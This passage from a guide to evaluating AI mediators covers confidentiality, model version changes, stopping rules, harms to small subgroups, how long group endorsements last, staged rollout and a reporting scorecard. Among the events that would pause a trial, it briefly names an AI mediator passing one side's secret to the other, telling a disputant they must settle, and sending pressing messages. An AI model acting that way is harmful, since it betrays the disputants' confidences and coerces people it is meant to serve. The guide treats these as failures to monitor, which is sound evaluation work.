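**Confidentiality.** The evaluator should ask separately for permission to check the outcome and permission to read the transcript. Checking the outcome requires only a case number, so people who want their conversation kept private can still join. The judge who would hear the case if mediation fails should never see what either side told the AI. Interviewers should also be careful not to reveal what one side said in private, as they can by asking the homeowner, "Would you have accepted $500?" after the plumber mentioned that figure only to the AI. Confidentiality is one reason there are so few studies of this kind, and the task force that Wissler reviewed the research for recommended giving researchers more access to mediations.

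**Changes of version.** Ideally, the AI stays the same until the last dispute has been assigned. If the operator has to update it, the court should keep assigning disputes to every group and compare the new version's disputes only with those assigned to other groups in the same weeks. Otherwise an apparent improvement might come from a change in the cases, such as fewer evictions in summer. Hackenburg and colleagues used six models, from ChatGPT-4o to GPT-5.4, over several experiments. Each experiment had its own control group, so they could estimate the AI's effect in each one. If the old version is still available, it is better to divide new AI disputes randomly between the two versions.

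The trial should have rules for stopping early, and an outside committee should check while it runs whether any group of disputants is doing worse with the AI. The committee should look separately at plaintiffs and defendants, and at people with and without lawyers. In a Maryland study, people with lawyers were more likely to feel they had expressed themselves in court than in mediation, while defendants were more likely than plaintiffs to feel this way in mediation. The researchers had to abandon many comparisons between demographic groups because they had too few people.

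Some events should pause the trial at once, such as the AI passing one side's secret to the other or telling someone that they have to settle. Harms that emerge gradually are harder to judge. If the committee tests for a difference five times during the trial, each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. The committee should therefore plan a few checks in advance and require stronger evidence to end the trial than to suspend it for one group while it investigates.

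Statistical tests alone won't protect a small group of participants. If a quarter of the disputes involve people who write in a second language, a trial with 564 disputes per arm would have about 141 of these disputes in each arm. It could reliably detect only a drop of about 17 percentage points or more in their rate of lasting resolutions. Twelve-month results would also come too late to protect most of these people. The committee should review the terms of their agreements, their complaints of pressure and any missed first payments as these come in.

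### Adapt the plan for group statements

Participants don't sign anything when their group approves a statement, so the trial needs a different main outcome. A sensible choice is the share of all original participants who still endorse the statement at a fixed later date. People who left early stay in the total. The evaluator should randomly assign whole groups to an AI-written statement, a statement by a trained facilitator, or an exchange of opinions with no statement.

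The best evidence that a follow-up matters comes from deliberation without AI. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024) followed 523 American voters who had spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing five national issues, and a control group of 844 who had not. By the end of the weekend, Republicans and Democrats had moved closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most. Ten months later, the participants' views had moved much of the way back, and the effects on policy views appeared to have disappeared when compared with the control group.

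But the weekend may have changed how people voted. A year later, the participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with four points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater political engagement. A researcher who had stopped measuring on the Sunday would have overestimated the lasting change in policy views and missed the possible change in voting.

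Fishkin and colleagues argue that participants' return to their old opinions doesn't undermine a public consultation, whose purpose is to find out what people think when they have just considered the arguments. This argument is convincing when a government makes a single decision soon afterwards, but less so when the participants have to live with the policy or vote for it again. The evaluator should therefore ask participants for their opinions again around the time the decision takes effect.

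Persuasion by AI fades too. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems moved opinions by 12.9 points immediately after the conversation but by only 1.9 points at the follow-up, while the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4. These systems argued for one side, whereas an AI mediator looks for common ground, so its effects may last longer. The figures still suggest that endorsement on the day could greatly overstate endorsement six months later.

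Four checks would show how solid an endorsement is.

- **Ask again after some weeks.** The researchers behind *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) waited at least four weeks and presented the second survey as an unrelated study, so people had less reason to repeat their earlier answers. Of the original participants, 82% replied, with no sign that some groups had dropped out more than others. An evaluator could also mix in statements from other groups on the same question. If people like those just as much, the AI may have written something too bland to object to.
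- **Add counter-arguments.** Half the participants, chosen at random, should first read the best case against the statement, written by people who reject it. A fair statement will lose some support, but it shouldn't lose much more than one by a trained facilitator.
- **Attach a real decision.** The best test is a council that has promised to act on the result. A cheaper one is to let people spend some of their own money. Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average than a control group. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.
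- **Ask the minority separately.** The evaluator should note who was in the minority before the discussion, and later ask them whether the statement still represents their view. Tessler and colleagues warn that a model predicting people's preferences may be less accurate for those who write in non-standard English. An evaluator can check this by comparing the predicted rankings with the real ones for each group.

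The sample-size adjustment for related answers matters more here. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.2 between members' answers, 500 participants provide about as much information as 278 people whose answers are independent.

### When a year is too long to wait

The twelve-month results will describe an old version of the model, because the developer will have replaced it several times by then. But much of what a trial tests belongs to the service rather than the model, such as whether the two sides share a chat, whether the AI may propose a price, and whether anyone sends reminders. A court can assign these features at random too, and its findings about private chats will probably stay useful for longer than its findings about one version of a model.

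A platform that handles 500 disputes a month could assign 1,220 of them in under three months, have three-month results within six months, and finish the trial with twelve-month results in about 15 months. If it keeps assigning disputes at random, it will get a new batch of twelve-month results every month.

In the meantime, the developer can release each new version in stages:

1. **Simulated disputes.** The old and new versions mediate the same simulated cases, which takes hours or days. Besides the overall gain in consensus, the benchmark by Yun and colleagues measures how much agreement changes over the five turns after each of the mediator's messages. A version whose messages often set the talks back shouldn't go any further.
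2. **Reviewed disputes.** The new version handles a few hundred low-value claims, with a human approving every message.
3. **A small random share.** One in ten disputes goes to the new version without review, and the rest stay with the old one. The share grows only if the early measures that have predicted lasting agreements hold up.
4. **Late results.** The developer withdraws or changes the version if its agreements turn out to break more often, and rechecks the early measures.

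The third stage depends on early measures that work, and nobody seems to have validated any for AI mediators, so the first trial can't rely on them. Until its results are in, a court could reasonably let an AI mediator handle disputes over $900 repair bills, where a bad agreement does limited damage and a judge can still step in. The court should wait for the results before using one in custody disputes, because parents may have to live with a bad arrangement for years.

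### The scorecard

The evaluator should fill in every line for each group in the trial, including the groups without an AI.

| What to report | When | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Main outcome:** share of all assigned disputes resolved and still holding, with the 95% range for each difference | 12 months | The operator reports only settled disputes |
| Numbers referred, refused, assigned, taking part and finished | End of session | Many people leave the AI's chat early |
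| How disputes ended: agreement, judgment, withdrawal or still open | 3 and 12 months | More withdrawals with the AI |
| Share of the money due that people have paid | 3 and 12 months | Payments stop when the reminders do |
| Returns to court, with missed payments and appeals listed separately | 12 months | Returns rise as settlements rise |
| Endorsement by both sides | End of session and 3 months | A steep fall between the two |
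| Whether both sides felt heard and free to refuse | End of session and 3 months | One side is much less positive |
| Mediator behaviour, from coded transcripts | End of session | More pressing or private messages after an update |
| Agreements outside the range a court would probably have ordered | End of session | The same kind of disputant keeps losing out |
| Results for the group of disputants that did worst | Every planned check | Too few people to tell |
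| Share of disputes with no known outcome | 3 and 12 months | More are missing from one group |
| AI versions used, with results for each | Throughout | Results from different versions combined |
| *For group statements, as the main outcome:* share of all participants who still endorse the text, with the minority shown separately | After some weeks and when the decision takes effect | Support falls most among the minority or after counter-arguments |
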